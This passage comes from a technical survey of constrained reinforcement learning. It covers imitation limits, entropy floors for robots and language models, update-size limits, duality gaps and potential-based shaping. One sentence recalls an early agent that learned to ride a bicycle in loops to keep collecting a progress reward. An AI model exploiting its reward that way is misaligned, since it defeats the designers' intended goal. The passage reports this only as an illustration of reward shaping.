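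SHAIL also finds its multiplier differently from M-PAC, which adjusts its multipliers within a single training run. SHAIL's multiplier λ weights the likelihood, so λ = 0 means learning from the shaping reward alone and a very large λ means pure imitation. SHAIL starts with λ = 1, optimises a policy, and raises λ until the policy meets the floor. It then repeatedly halves the interval between a value that is too low and one that is high enough, and keeps the feasible policy with the most shaping reward. This requires a separate policy optimisation, with several random restarts, for every λ it tries, but SHAIL does check the floor before it returns a policy.

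Judah and colleagues prove an error bound for a simplified case in which the learner chooses from a finite set of deterministic policies that includes the teacher's. Let the error be the probability that the learned policy disagrees with the teacher anywhere in a random demonstration. If the learner matches all N demonstrations exactly and maximises the shaping reward among the policies that do, then with probability at least 1 − δ

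error ≤ (1/N) · log( M/δ )

where M is the number of policies whose shaping reward is at least as high as the teacher's. Without shaping, M is the number of all policies in the set. With a million policies, 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.17. If only 1,000 policies score as well as the teacher, it drops to 0.10.

A bad shaping reward cannot make the bound worse than the one for pure imitation, because M cannot exceed the total number of policies. The actual error may still be worse, because an adversarial reward could favor whichever policy matches the demonstrations but behaves worst everywhere else. Ordinary supervised learning would have no particular bias toward that policy.

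The driving experiments used a simulated motorway with three lanes and two shoulders. The shaping reward penalised only collisions and driving on the shoulder. One simulated teacher preferred the right-hand lane and kept its distance, while another preferred to tailgate small cars but not large ones. In cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, the shaping reward covered balance but not the teacher's preferred position for the cart. Over 50 repetitions of each experiment, SHAIL generally did better than either pure imitation or learning from the shaping reward alone. In new driving situations, its advantage was largest when demonstrations were scarce.

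In the handwriting task, the learner labelled the letters of a word from left to right, with a penalty for letter pairs that are rare in English. SHAIL had no advantage at first but gained one as the examples accumulated. Judah and colleagues suspect that the early examples did not cover the whole alphabet, and that the penalty on rare pairs cannot help a learner recognise a letter that is missing from its examples.

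They also tried a shaping reward that contradicted the teacher, penalising all tailgating although the teacher tailgated small cars. SHAIL did worse than with the consistent reward, but it reproduced the demonstrations about as well as pure imitation and still generalised better than it. The floor preserved the teacher's habit in the situations where the demonstrations showed it. All the teachers were programs and the policies were simple linear models, so the result may not carry over to human demonstrators and large networks.

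*Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints* (Vlastelica, Cheng et al., 2023) later made imitation a constraint too. It trains a set of skills to be as different from one another as possible while keeping the states each skill visits within a KL limit of the states an expert visits. Each skill has its own multiplier, which shrinks the reward for being different when that skill strays too far from the expert. The KL divergence compares how often policies visit each state, so it has a natural zero, which M-PAC's GAIL cost lacks, and the expert's recordings need not include actions.

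### A teacher whose weight depends on results

A fixed limit on divergence from a teacher works well when the teacher is worth copying throughout training. Some teachers are useful only for a while, and others cannot be copied because they know things the student does not. *TGRL* (Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the second problem with a maze containing a goal and a trap, which swap places at random. The teacher can see which is which and walks straight to the goal. The student can tell them apart only after touching a button, which the teacher never needs to do. A student that imitates the teacher perfectly therefore skips the button, goes left or right with equal probability at the last junction, and succeeds half the time.

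TGRL (Teacher Guided Reinforcement Learning) trains two policies. The main policy learns from the task reward and the teacher, and an auxiliary policy learns from the task reward alone. The constraint is that the main policy must earn at least as much task reward:

maximise J(π) − α C(π) subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_aux)

C is the total penalty for choosing actions that the teacher considers unlikely. In the Lagrangian, the task reward has a weight of 1 + λ and the penalty a weight of α, so the teacher's relative weight is α/(1 + λ). The multiplier follows the difference in results:

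λ ← max( 0, λ − μ ( J(π) − J(π_aux) ) )

Here μ is the step size. (The paper's pseudocode has a plus sign before μ, but its derivation gives a minus.) When the main policy performs better than the auxiliary policy, the teacher seems to be helping, so λ falls and the teacher's weight rises; the reverse happens when the auxiliary policy performs better. Shenfeld and colleagues set α to 3 and start λ at 9, which gives the teacher an initial weight of 0.3 and a maximum of 3.

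The hardest task in the TGRL paper was to turn a pen to a given orientation with a simulated robot hand that had only touch sensors. The teacher, which could also observe the pen's position and speed, succeeded 78% of the time. TGRL succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 54% for pure imitation and 47% for learning from the reward alone. The teacher's weight was high at first and declined as the agent improved. This adaptive weight also gave a better final result than the fixed weights tested on the same task.

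The TGRL paper compares TGRL with COSIL, which resembles M-PAC's cloning constraint because it adjusts the teacher's weight to keep the student at a chosen distance from the teacher. With the best of eight distances for each task, COSIL did about as well as TGRL on three of four tasks. Averaged over all eight distances, it did much worse. A divergence threshold therefore still needs tuning when nobody knows beforehand how closely the student should resemble the teacher. TGRL used the same settings on every task, but it requires training a second policy.

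### When the demonstrator is flawed

M-PAC's human demonstrations for the game *Ms. Pac-Man* came from one play-tester who was not an expert. Under a fixed KL limit, imitating such a player can hold a good agent back. A divergence of 0.1 lets a move that the player makes 1% of the time rise to only 8%, even if it is the best move. Durugkar and colleagues acknowledge that M-PAC may miss the optimal policy when the preferences are poor guides to good behaviour. They also expect weight to shift away from imitation, but this may not happen once the agent plays better than the demonstrator, because it can then gain reward by diverging as far as the limit allows, which keeps the multiplier high.

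TGRL is better suited to surpassing a teacher. In the maze with the button, Shenfeld and colleagues gave it teachers that succeeded 100%, 80% and 40% of the time, and the student reached 100% with all of them. In a harder lava maze, students with teachers of the same three grades reached 100%, 97% and 65%. Learning from the reward alone never solved that maze, so the auxiliary policy may have been too weak to show when the teacher was hindering the student. They acknowledge as a limitation that the constraint has little effect if the auxiliary policy fails to learn. The two policies share their recorded experience partly to prevent that failure.

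TGRL, however, assumes that the task reward is right. In the marble game, the agent trained on the reward alone scored higher than the constrained one but broke the demonstrators' rules about 20 times as often. TGRL's update would respond to that higher score by reducing the weight on imitation, even though those rules were the reason for using demonstrations. SHAIL's floor stays fixed even when other behaviour would earn more reward, so SHAIL is safer when the designer trusts the demonstrator more than the reward. But the floor also preserves the demonstrator's mistakes, and it protects the teacher's wishes only in situations that the demonstrations cover. M-PAC's limit applies in every state, but in unfamiliar ones it relies on the cloned policy's estimate of what the teacher would have done, which may be wrong.

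## How are randomness and slow change written as constraints?

M-PAC also limits divergence from a reference policy when there is no demonstrator. To keep the agent random, it uses a reference policy that chooses every action with equal probability. To keep the agent from changing abruptly, it uses a lagging copy of the agent. The multipliers work as before, but the second limit has quite different consequences because its reference policy changes over time.

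### A floor under the entropy

Let q be the uniform policy, which gives each of the |A| available actions a probability of 1/|A|. The divergence from it is

KL(π ‖ q) = Σ π(a|s) log( π(a|s) · |A| ) = log |A| − H(π)

Limiting this cost to l therefore keeps the entropy at or above log |A| − l. With two actions and a limit of 0.19, the entropy must be at least 0.50, so the agent can pick either action at most about 80% of the time.

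The usual alternative is an entropy bonus with a constant weight w. Durugkar and colleagues object that this bonus affects the policy even when the policy is nowhere near deterministic. With two actions, the bonus pulls the favoured action's probability p back towards one half with strength w log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.41w when p is 0.6 and 1.39w when p is 0.8. The limit exerts no pull until p exceeds 0.8, unless an earlier violation has left the multiplier above zero.

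The difference matters mostly early in training. If the two actions have rewards of 1 and 0, always picking the better one earns the most, so an agent that learns for long enough will reach the floor. It then keeps picking the better action 80% of the time, with a multiplier of about 0.72. In M-PAC's pendulum experiment, the policy never became predictable enough to reach the floor, and the multiplier stayed at zero.

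The effect of a threshold depends on the set of actions. Under the same limit of 0.19, an agent with 18 joystick moves can use one move at most 24% of the time if it uses the others equally often. The formula also needs a finite number of actions. For a continuous action, such as a motor command between −1 and 1, the entropy of a uniform distribution over an interval is the logarithm of the interval's width. This is 0.69 for the full range and −1 for an interval 0.37 wide, so a lower limit on the entropy can be negative.

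### Soft actor-critic's temperature is a multiplier

To adjust soft actor-critic's temperature, the weight on its entropy bonus, Haarnoja and colleagues start from a constrained problem:

maximise J(π) subject to E[ −log π(a|s) ] ≥ H_min

The average of −log π(a|s) is the policy's entropy, and H_min is the floor. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the Lagrangian is

J(π) + λ ( H(π) − H_min )

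Apart from the constant λ H_min, this expression is the return plus λ times the entropy, which is what soft actor-critic maximises at temperature λ. The temperature is therefore the multiplier on the entropy floor. Like M-PAC's multipliers, it rises while the policy violates the limit and falls towards zero otherwise.

The full derivation sets a floor on entropy at every time step and works backwards. The agent's last choice has no later consequences, and a minimum over λ can replace the floor at that step. The reward and weighted entropy of that step then become part of the value of the step before, where the same argument applies. This gives each step its own temperature. The practical algorithm uses a single temperature for all steps, and alternates between one gradient step on the policy and one on the temperature. As with M-PAC, using neural networks means the problem lacks the convexity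 that would guarantee convergence.

The floor applies to the average over states because the agent should act precisely where one action is clearly best and experiment where the best action is uncertain. Soft actor-critic also includes later entropy in its value estimates, so it favours actions that lead to states where acting randomly loses little reward. M-PAC's loss lacks this effect, as with the fork in the earlier example. On simulated robots, the automatic temperature worked well across all the tasks, whereas the fixed temperature had to be tuned for each one.

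### A minimum or a target?

According to Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, the usual update turns the minimum on entropy into an equality. Whenever the entropy rises above the minimum, the temperature falls, and the entropy drops back. In Kobayashi's simulations, the entropy of ordinary soft actor-critic settled almost exactly at the minimum, although the algorithm was originally meant to act as randomly as possible while still succeeding.

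The observation is correct, but the update still solves the problem that Haarnoja and colleagues wrote down. The temperature cannot go below zero, so nothing would push the entropy down to the floor if a more random policy had a higher return. They expected the floor to bind because an agent that can observe the full state always has a deterministic best policy. The disagreement is about whether to seek the highest return with at least a certain amount of randomness, as they do, or to add randomness wherever the task permits it, as Kobayashi wants, which a floor alone doesn't require.

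Kobayashi's remedy is a second network that outputs a slack Δ(s) ≥ 0, which raises the entropy target in state s to H_min + Δ(s). Training adjusts the slack to close the gap when the policy's entropy is far from this target, and gradually shrinks the slack when the two are close. The tests covered three simulated robots in two simulators, with 24 training runs for each combination of task and method. Random noise replaced 5% or 20% of the actions. The modified agents were more random, made smaller movements and generally earned more reward than the ordinary agents under these disturbances.

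Without disturbances, the modified version was sometimes worse. On a real robot arm guided by a person's hand, its average return was 19.5, against 6.6 for the unmodified version, but the standard deviations were 51 and 72. When the arm carried an unfamiliar weight, settings with no learning beat both versions. Kobayashi acknowledges that training did not push the entropy back far enough to test the lower bound, and suspects that the final entropy may depend on the slack network's starting values.

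### Entropy over a whole trajectory

Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind Your Entropy*, accept an equality and change the quantity it applies to:

E[ H(s₀) + γ H(s₁) + γ² H(s₂) + … ] = budget

H(s) is the policy's entropy in state s. One critic estimates future rewards and another estimates future entropy. Ordinary soft actor-critic combines the two in a single estimate, with entropy weighted by the temperature, so changing the temperature also changes the quantity the critic has to learn.

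They also criticise the usual method for requiring the same entropy in every state, but this overstates the difference, since Haarnoja and colleagues constrain an average. The discounted sum is also an average over the states the policy visits, weighted towards earlier states and then divided by 1 − γ. The two constraints would be the same if both algorithms measured that average along the agent's current path. Soft actor-critic instead averages over stored states, many of which older policies visited. The entropy critic also starts from stored states but predicts how random the current policy will be afterwards.

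Zhan and colleagues tested the parts separately on a simulated humanoid, with five runs each. The baseline, a recent variant of soft actor-critic, had an average return of 10,829. Lowering its entropy target raised this to 11,455, separate critics raised it to 11,786, and the trajectory constraint raised it to 12,542. The standard deviations ranged from 243 to 404.

Over a third of the total gain therefore came from the lower target, which was 20 times as negative as usual. An average entropy of −20 for each motor command corresponds to an interval about two billionths wide, so this target permits an almost deterministic policy. Zhan and colleagues used it for the two robots that fall most easily when they act at random, and used the usual target for the other six tasks. The target still needs tuning, and part of the evidence for the method reflects the humanoid's need for less randomness.

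### Holding a language model's entropy near a target

Researchers usually measure a language model's randomness as the entropy of its next-token probabilities, averaged over the tokens of sampled responses. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes how this average often drops rapidly, an effect called entropy collapse, when the model trains on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. GRPO, the most common algorithm for such training, scores each response against others to the same prompt. If all the responses are alike, they receive the same score and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

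*CE-GPPO* (2025) describes a constant bonus as a common countermeasure. This is the same kind of bonus that M-PAC was meant to replace, and it is just as hard to tune. In *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* (2025), small weights on the bonus failed to prevent collapse, while a weight of 0.1 caused accuracy to drop suddenly and responses to become much longer on both datasets tested.

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an entropy bonus whose weight starts at zero and adjusts during training. The target entropy is 0.2, roughly that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05. As *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) restates the rule, the weight rises by a fixed amount when the entropy is below the target and falls by the same amount otherwise. Skywork's step is 0.005, so ten updates in a row below the target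 raise the weight from 0 to 0.05. The bonus applies only while the entropy is at or below the target.

This is close to M-PAC's floor. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, an entropy of 0.2 corresponds to a divergence of 11.7 from the uniform policy. But M-PAC's multiplier changes in proportion to the violation and continues to act for a while after the entropy recovers. When Skywork trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, the entropy generally stayed above 0.2 while scores on a 2024 mathematics competition improved steadily.

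A target of 0.2 may not suit another model. *Revisiting Entropy Regularization* derives the target from the model's initial entropy, because useful exploration seems to require an entropy somewhat below the starting level. Models appear to gain accuracy by losing entropy, so a floor that is too high would block that gain.

Other researchers change the training algorithm instead. DAPO, for example, loosens the cap on how much a token's probability can rise in one update, which leaves more room for rare tokens. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a theoretical account of why DAPO preserves entropy while GRPO tends to collapse, and argues that engineers should monitor and control entropy throughout training. Its methods outperformed both algorithms on mathematics problems and on tasks that involve operating apps. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving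 Perspective* (2026) reviews work that also links entropy to this cap, as well as to the number of updates on old data and the variety of the training data.

### Limits on a single update

An agent's advantage estimates come from the behaviour of its previous policy, so they become less reliable as the new policy moves away. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO, 2015) therefore limits each update. Lazić, Hao and colleagues (2021), in *Optimization Issues in KL-Constrained Approximate Policy Iteration*, state its problem as

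maximise E[ A(s, a) ] subject to E[ KL(π_old ‖ π) ] ≤ l

TRPO calculates a step and shortens it until it meets the limit. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO, 2017) is simpler. Its best-known version compares an action's new probability with its old one and ignores further gains once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. If an action with a probability of 0.5 turned out well, that sample stops raising the probability once it reaches 0.6. This version uses no multiplier, and nothing in it lowers the probability again if other samples raise it past 0.6.

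*V-MPO* (Song, Abdolmaleki and colleagues, 2019) uses two limits with learned multipliers. It first selects the better half of the recorded actions and weights each in proportion to exp(A/λ). The multiplier λ keeps these weights within a KL limit of the old policy, much as in the earlier two-action example. The network then learns to imitate the weighted actions. A second limit restricts how much the network itself changes, because training on some states also changes its behaviour in states missing from the batch. Without this second limit, a simulated humanoid that had to run and jump over gaps learned poorly.

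| Method | Reference policy | Effect of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO | Policy before the update | Shortens the step |
| PPO, clipped version | Policy that collected the data | Ignores further gains |
| V-MPO | Copy replaced at regular intervals | Raises a multiplier |
| M-PAC | Moving average of past parameters | Raises a multiplier |

V-MPO used no entropy bonus in any of these experiments, although policy gradient methods usually need a carefully tuned one to prevent collapse. Limiting how much the policy changes can apparently partly substitute for an entropy floor.

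### Why M-PAC's limit is a speed limit

M-PAC compares the policy's parameters θ with a second set θ′, which it updates by

θ′ ← η θ + (1 − η) θ′

The number η is small, so θ′ is a moving average that follows θ slowly. Suppose that θ moves at a steady speed v per update, and call the lag δ = θ − θ′. Each update adds v to the lag, while the moving average closes a fraction η of it:

δ_next = (1 − η) δ + v

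The lag stops growing when η δ = v, or δ = v/η. For small lags, the divergence between the two policies is about ½ F δ². The curvature F measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to the parameters. A limit of l on the divergence therefore requires

½ F (v/η)² ≤ l, or v ≤ η √(2l/F)

This limits how fast the policy can change, but not how far it can eventually move. Suppose a policy draws its action from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that F = 1/0.1² = 100 for the mean. If η and l are both 0.01, the lag can be at most 0.014, and the mean can move by at most 0.00014 per update. If the mean keeps moving at that rate in one direction, after 10,000 updates it is 1.4, or 14 standard deviations, from its starting point. The divergence from the starting policy after N such updates is l(ηN)², which here is 100, or 10,000 times the limit. A fixed reference policy with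 the same limit would have kept the mean within 0.014 of its starting point.

The cap limits only sustained movement. A policy that has not been changing can jump by the full 0.014 in one update, a hundred times the steady speed, without breaking the limit. M-PAC's multiplier also rises only after a violation, whereas TRPO checks each step before taking it. M-PAC therefore protects less against a single bad update than against fast drift.

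Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) argue in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* that the right thing to control is how fast the policy changes. PPO normally uses one old policy both to correct for how the data were collected and to restrain the update. They argue that only the correction needs the policy that collected the data, while any recent policy can restrain the update. To test this, they trained agents on 16 video games with deliberately outdated data. When one policy served both purposes, even short delays reduced performance. With separate policies, performance barely fell until the data were about eight rounds old, or more than 500,000 game steps.

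Hilton and colleagues also use a moving average as the reference policy. Its average age is 1/η − 1 updates, or 99 updates when η = 0.01. When they reduced the number of games running in parallel from 256 to 1, they adjusted η to keep this age constant in game steps and rescaled the other settings to match. The average normalised score changed by only 0.052.

### A moving reference with a fixed weight

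Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, apply a moving average to language models but give the divergence a fixed weight w. Their equations show how this differs from a limit. If the reward gradient g is steady and the learning rate is α, the policy's speed settles at

v = α g · η / ( η + α w F )

The penalty reduces the speed by a constant factor, so a gradient twice as large still moves the policy twice as fast. With a speed limit, the multiplier would rise until the speed fell back to the limit.

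A heavy penalty can also destabilise training. When α w F exceeds 2 − η, each correction overshoots and the lag swings by growing amounts. The same condition applies to a multiplier. With a single parameter, if an unrestrained step, αg, is more than twice the permitted lag, the multiplier must exceed this threshold to enforce the limit. A very tight limit on change is therefore unsafe with a high learning rate.

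In Zhang and Ba's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.9% on a set of olympiad problems, compared with 50.8% for GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model that answered questions with a search engine improved from 29.7% to 45.8% on one benchmark. Both experiments used the moving average together with a more accurate estimate of the divergence, so they do not show how much the moving average contributes.

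Zhang and Ba recommend penalising the divergence token by token in the loss, because they found no benefit in long reasoning tasks from penalising it over the whole text. Shah and colleagues, who used another estimate in the loss, got different results. The token-by-token version also suits slow change better, because the designer wants the model to change slowly whatever it writes and has no reason to steer it towards texts on which its old and new versions agree.

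### When a fixed weight is steadier

An exact limit on each update can make an agent overreact to noise. Lazić and colleagues demonstrate this with two actions whose average rewards are 0.25 and −0.25. The rewards have random noise of variance 1, and the agent updates its policy after each round of 20 trials. The worse action will look better in at least 13% of rounds. TRPO then moves towards it as far as the limit allows, however small the apparent advantage. With a limit of 0.1, an agent that always picked the better action would drop to picking it 90% of the time.

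With a fixed weight on the divergence, the policy moves in proportion to the estimated advantage, so errors in opposite directions cancel out over time. In runs of 100 rounds, the fixed-weight version converged to the better action, while TRPO kept returning to the worse one. On simulated control tasks, a constrained method also found good policies, but it tended to converge more slowly and oscillate more near the best policy than the penalised methods did. Lazić and colleagues attribute TRPO's success in practice at least partly to good advantage estimates.

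M-PAC should be less vulnerable to this problem. Within a round its multiplier acts like a fixed weight, so a small error in the advantages moves the policy only slightly. Because the multiplier changes slowly, M-PAC is late to stop a bad update, but it also doesn't take the largest permitted step every time.

### Aids to learning and requirements on the result

Limiting how fast the policy changes helps almost only with learning. Once the parameters stop changing, the moving average catches up and the divergence falls to zero, whatever the policy does. The constraint therefore rules out no final policy, and an agent can still drift slowly into bad behaviour. Slow change is valuable in itself mainly when an agent keeps learning while people work beside it, because a sudden change in behaviour could endanger them even if the new behaviour were better.

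An entropy floor still affects the agent after training. In the example with two actions, the agent loses 0.2 of the possible reward on every choice. If the randomness was only for exploration, the designer can remove it after training. Haarnoja and colleagues did this on the simulated benchmarks, testing soft actor-critic with its average action instead of a random one.

Even the robustness that people value in random policies may come from acting at random during training. Haarnoja and colleagues trained a four-legged robot for about two hours on flat ground, and it could then climb a slope, push through wooden blocks and walk down steps. They attribute this to the entropy bonus used in training. An agent that often acts at random gets into more awkward situations and learns to recover from them, and it keeps that skill when it later stops acting at random.

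Some products need randomness even after training. A game opponent should be hard to predict, and a writing assistant should offer different suggestions when someone asks twice. For these, the designer has to keep the floor on randomness and accept the lost reward. The right threshold depends on how much variety users want, which may differ from the amount that made training work best.

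## What can constraints express that a shaped reward cannot?

Once the multipliers have settled, a constrained agent maximises an ordinary weighted sum. A designer who knew the multipliers' final values in advance could have used them as fixed weights from the start. Le and colleagues apply this argument widely, treating entropy bonuses, penalties for straying from demonstrations and restrictions on policy updates as constrained problems written in another notation.

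In their proof, suppose a policy is the best one for some weight on a cost, and set the threshold to the cost that this policy incurs. If another policy earned a higher return within that threshold, it would also have a better weighted sum, which contradicts the assumption. Every weight therefore has a matching threshold. The converse relies on swapping the minimum and the maximum, after which the best policy under a threshold is also a best policy for the final multiplier.

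However, the argument shows only that the constrained policy is among those that maximise the weighted sum. If several policies tie for the maximum, the designer can't tell from the right weight alone which of them to use. Such ties are common with costs on actions, such as a cost for collisions, but a KL cost rules them out.

### An action to take 30% of the time

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. The first has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, the second has neither, and the designer allows an average cost of 0.3. An agent that takes the first action with probability p has an average reward of p and an average cost of p, so the best feasible policy takes it 30% of the time.

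With a fixed weight w on the cost, the agent maximises p(1 − w). It always takes the first action if w is below 1 and never takes it if w is above 1. At exactly 1, every policy scores zero, so training doesn't favour any of them. The expert car from the introduction has the same problem. Its best policy under a limit of one collision an hour is half-and-half driving, but no fine makes that policy score higher than all the others.

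Any reward that depends only on the state and the action has at least one best policy that is deterministic, so no such reward can make the randomized 30% policy the only best one. This qualifies the reward hypothesis, since even a goal as simple as "at most 30% of the time" needs more than a reward on states and actions.

Fixed weights can produce a compromise if the environment offers one as an action. If a third action has a reward of 0.8 and a cost of 0.5, the agent chooses it every time under any weight between 0.4 and 1.6. The best policy within the cost limit of 0.3 is still a mixture, in which the agent takes the third action 60% of the time and the zero-cost action otherwise, for an average reward of 0.48.

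The limit does correspond to a weighted sum if the weight can depend on the policy. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under Slater's condition, constrained reinforcement learning is equivalent to optimising against the worst weights in a set. In the two-action example, suppose the weight on the excess cost, p − 0.3, can range from 0 to 2. The worst weight is 0 when p is below 0.3, which gives a score of p, and 2 when p is above 0.3, which gives a score of 0.6 − p. The score therefore peaks at 0.3, as the designer wanted.

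Liu and colleagues require only that the set of multipliers contain a correct one, which is 1 here. This guarantees the right score but not the right policy. If the multiplier ranges only from 0 to 1, every policy with p of 0.3 or more has a worst score of 0.3, including the policy that always takes the costly action. The range has to extend past the correct multiplier to rule out violations.

The practical difference may be small in a large environment. With finitely many states and one constraint, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. Unless the choice in that state matters a great deal, a deterministic policy can come close to the optimum.

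### What a zero duality gap guarantees

The duality gap is the difference between the best return under the limits and the value that the multipliers give when they make the Lagrangian's maximum as low as possible. (The Lagrangian here has its sign reversed, so that higher is better.) In the two-action example, that maximum is

g(λ) = max(0, 1 − λ) + 0.3 λ

The dual function is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 0.3. The best feasible policy also has an average reward of 0.3, so the duality gap is zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, if the rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds.

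The result is surprising because the return is not a concave function of the action probabilities, and such problems often have a duality gap. The proof works with occupancy measures, or visit frequencies, which GAIL also uses, because the return and the costs are weighted sums of them. For any blend of two policies' frequencies, a single policy produces that blend by mixing the two policies in each state according to how often each gets there. The best return is therefore a concave function of the thresholds, so there is no duality gap. If the agent can use any policy, it doesn't need the collection of policies that Le and colleagues keep.

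Paternain and colleagues conclude that limits and fixed weights trace the same Pareto front, the set of outcomes where improving one objective must worsen another. This is true of the two-action example, but the front there is a straight line, and every point on it is optimal at a weight of 1. A designer can therefore find the line by varying the weight but cannot use the weight to pick a point on it.

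A neural network can represent only some policies, and then a gap may appear. Let ε be the largest error, summed over the actions in a state, that the network must make when it imitates an arbitrary policy. Paternain and colleagues bound the loss by

( B₀ + B Σ λ_k ) · ε / (1 − γ)

B₀ and B are the largest magnitudes of the task reward and of the constrained quantities, and the multipliers are those of a slightly stricter problem. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01, B₀ = B = 1 and a multiplier of 1, the bound is 2, while returns can reach 100. The bound is weakest for limits that are hard to meet, because their multipliers are large.

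In an example that illustrates the theory, an agent must cross a grid by one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. When a shortest-path algorithm found the exact best policy for each multiplier, the duality gap effectively vanished. With a single policy gradient step per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly. Forcing the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike widened the gap, and with the coarsest grouping the agent couldn't learn to reach the goal.

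The assumption about networks can fail. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that many policy networks output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they cannot approximate every policy. Suppose an agent cannot randomise at all and has the original two actions plus a third with a reward of 0.2 and a cost of 0.3. Under the limit of 0.3, its best choice is the third action. But for every value of the multiplier, one of the other two actions scores higher, so the Lagrangian method never selects the third. The duality gap is 0.1, and the method can enforce the limit only by giving up the reward of 0.2.

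A duality gap can also appear when the designer is unsure how the environment behaves and wants the policy to do well in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which one transition probability may lie anywhere in a range, and the gap is positive unless that range is a single point. Blending occupancy measures requires one fixed environment, but the worst-case environment can change with the policy and can differ between the reward and the cost.

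Paternain and colleagues do not claim that their theorem covers limits on divergence, though they expect that it could be adapted. It can be if the reference policy is fixed, because the total discounted divergence is then a convex function of the occupancy measure, so blending two policies that meet the limit gives a third that also meets it. M-PAC's cost for fooling a classifier lacks this property, because its threshold can accept agents that copy the demonstrator often or almost never but reject those in between.

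### Multipliers as memory

A zero duality gap gives the designer the best return and the right multiplier, but not necessarily the policy. The same four researchers made this point in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021), using the example of a guard who must spend at least a third of the time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a base. The guard can go from the base to either region, and from a region can stay or return to the base.

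A guard who flips a coin at every step solves the problem, spending a third of the time in each place. No fixed weights make this the only best policy. If time at the base has a weight of 1 and both regions have less, the best guard returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half the time there. If one region has the highest weight, the best guard never leaves it. If all three weights are equal, every policy is equally good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues argue that such cases are widespread, because constrained problems often need random policies, while a deterministic policy can always maximize a weighted sum.

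One solution is to include the multipliers in the policy's state. During training, the agent learns the best behaviour for each of many multiplier values. After training, the multipliers continue to rise when the agent falls behind on a requirement and fall when it gets ahead, and the agent switches between behaviours as they change.

In the two-action example, with a step size of 0.1, the multiplier rises by 0.07 each time the agent takes the costly action and falls by 0.03 each time it doesn't. The agent takes the costly action whenever the multiplier is below 1. Once the multiplier hovers around 1, three rises of 0.07 balance seven falls of 0.03, so the agent takes the costly action three times in ten. It does this without randomizing, because the multiplier tracks how much cost the agent has incurred.

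Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most half the step size times the square of the largest single-step deviation from a requirement. The proof assumes that Slater's condition holds and that each batch of steps gives an unbiased estimate of the current policy's averages. They also tested a continuous version with four regions, which the agent had to visit at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. All 100 runs, each of 200,000 steps, met the requirements.

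These guarantees apply to the long run. If the multiplier starts at zero in the two-action example, the agent takes the costly action 15 times before it first stops. The agent also has to measure its costs for as long as it operates, which may be difficult when they come from human judgements.

Ordinary primal-dual training also meets the limit on average over the whole of training in these problems, but it oscillates, so a designer who stops it at a particular round may get a policy far from the best one. An agent already trained with all the multipliers can switch behaviour at once, while ordinary primal-dual training takes longer. In the guard problem, one multiplier passed 1 after about 382,000 rounds, but the policy took until about round 390,000 to relearn the behaviour this required.

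Le and colleagues draw one policy at random from all those kept during training, which also gives the right average. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues object that this means storing a copy of the network for every round, since averaging the parameters of two networks does not average their behaviour.

Memory alone would also let an ordinary reward describe the guard's task. A guard who repeats the cycle of base, first region, first region, base, second region, second region spends exactly a third of the time in each place without randomness. If the state records the position in the cycle, rewarding the guard for following the cycle makes this schedule the best policy. But the designer must then work out the schedule in advance, which the constraint was supposed to make unnecessary.

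### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Designers often add terms to a reward only to help the agent learn, but careless additions can also change its final behavior. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle received a reward for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward on every lap.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state a potential Φ(s), such as minus the distance to the goal, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward:

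F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an endless sequence of steps with bounded potentials, the discounted shaping terms sum to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This shifts every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. If γ is 1, a cyclist gains 2 for riding from 10 metres away to 8 metres away and loses 2 for riding back, so the round trip earns no net shaping reward.

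Ng and his co-authors also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. For instance, a designer who knows that an action is never worth taking can safely lower its reward further. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by characterising all the changes that preserve the best policies.

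A constraint that changes the best policy therefore cannot be equivalent to a potential. The car is penalized 1 for every collision, and nothing on the way back to its starting point offsets this. If the penalty did cancel around a loop, the car's best policy would be as reckless as before. Designers use potentials when they are happy with the policy that has the highest task reward but worry that the agent won't find it, and constraints when they think that policy is unacceptable.

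The distinction matters for imitation because demonstrations can be used either as a constraint or to build a shaping potential. Under M-PAC's KL limit, a poor demonstrator can hold back a good agent. A potential built from the same demonstrations, such as an estimate of how well the demonstrator does from each state, doesn't change which policy is best, but it also doesn't protect the demonstrator's unstated rules, such as the forbidden zones in the marble game. The limit that keeps the policy changing slowly acts more like a potential, since it rules out no final policy.

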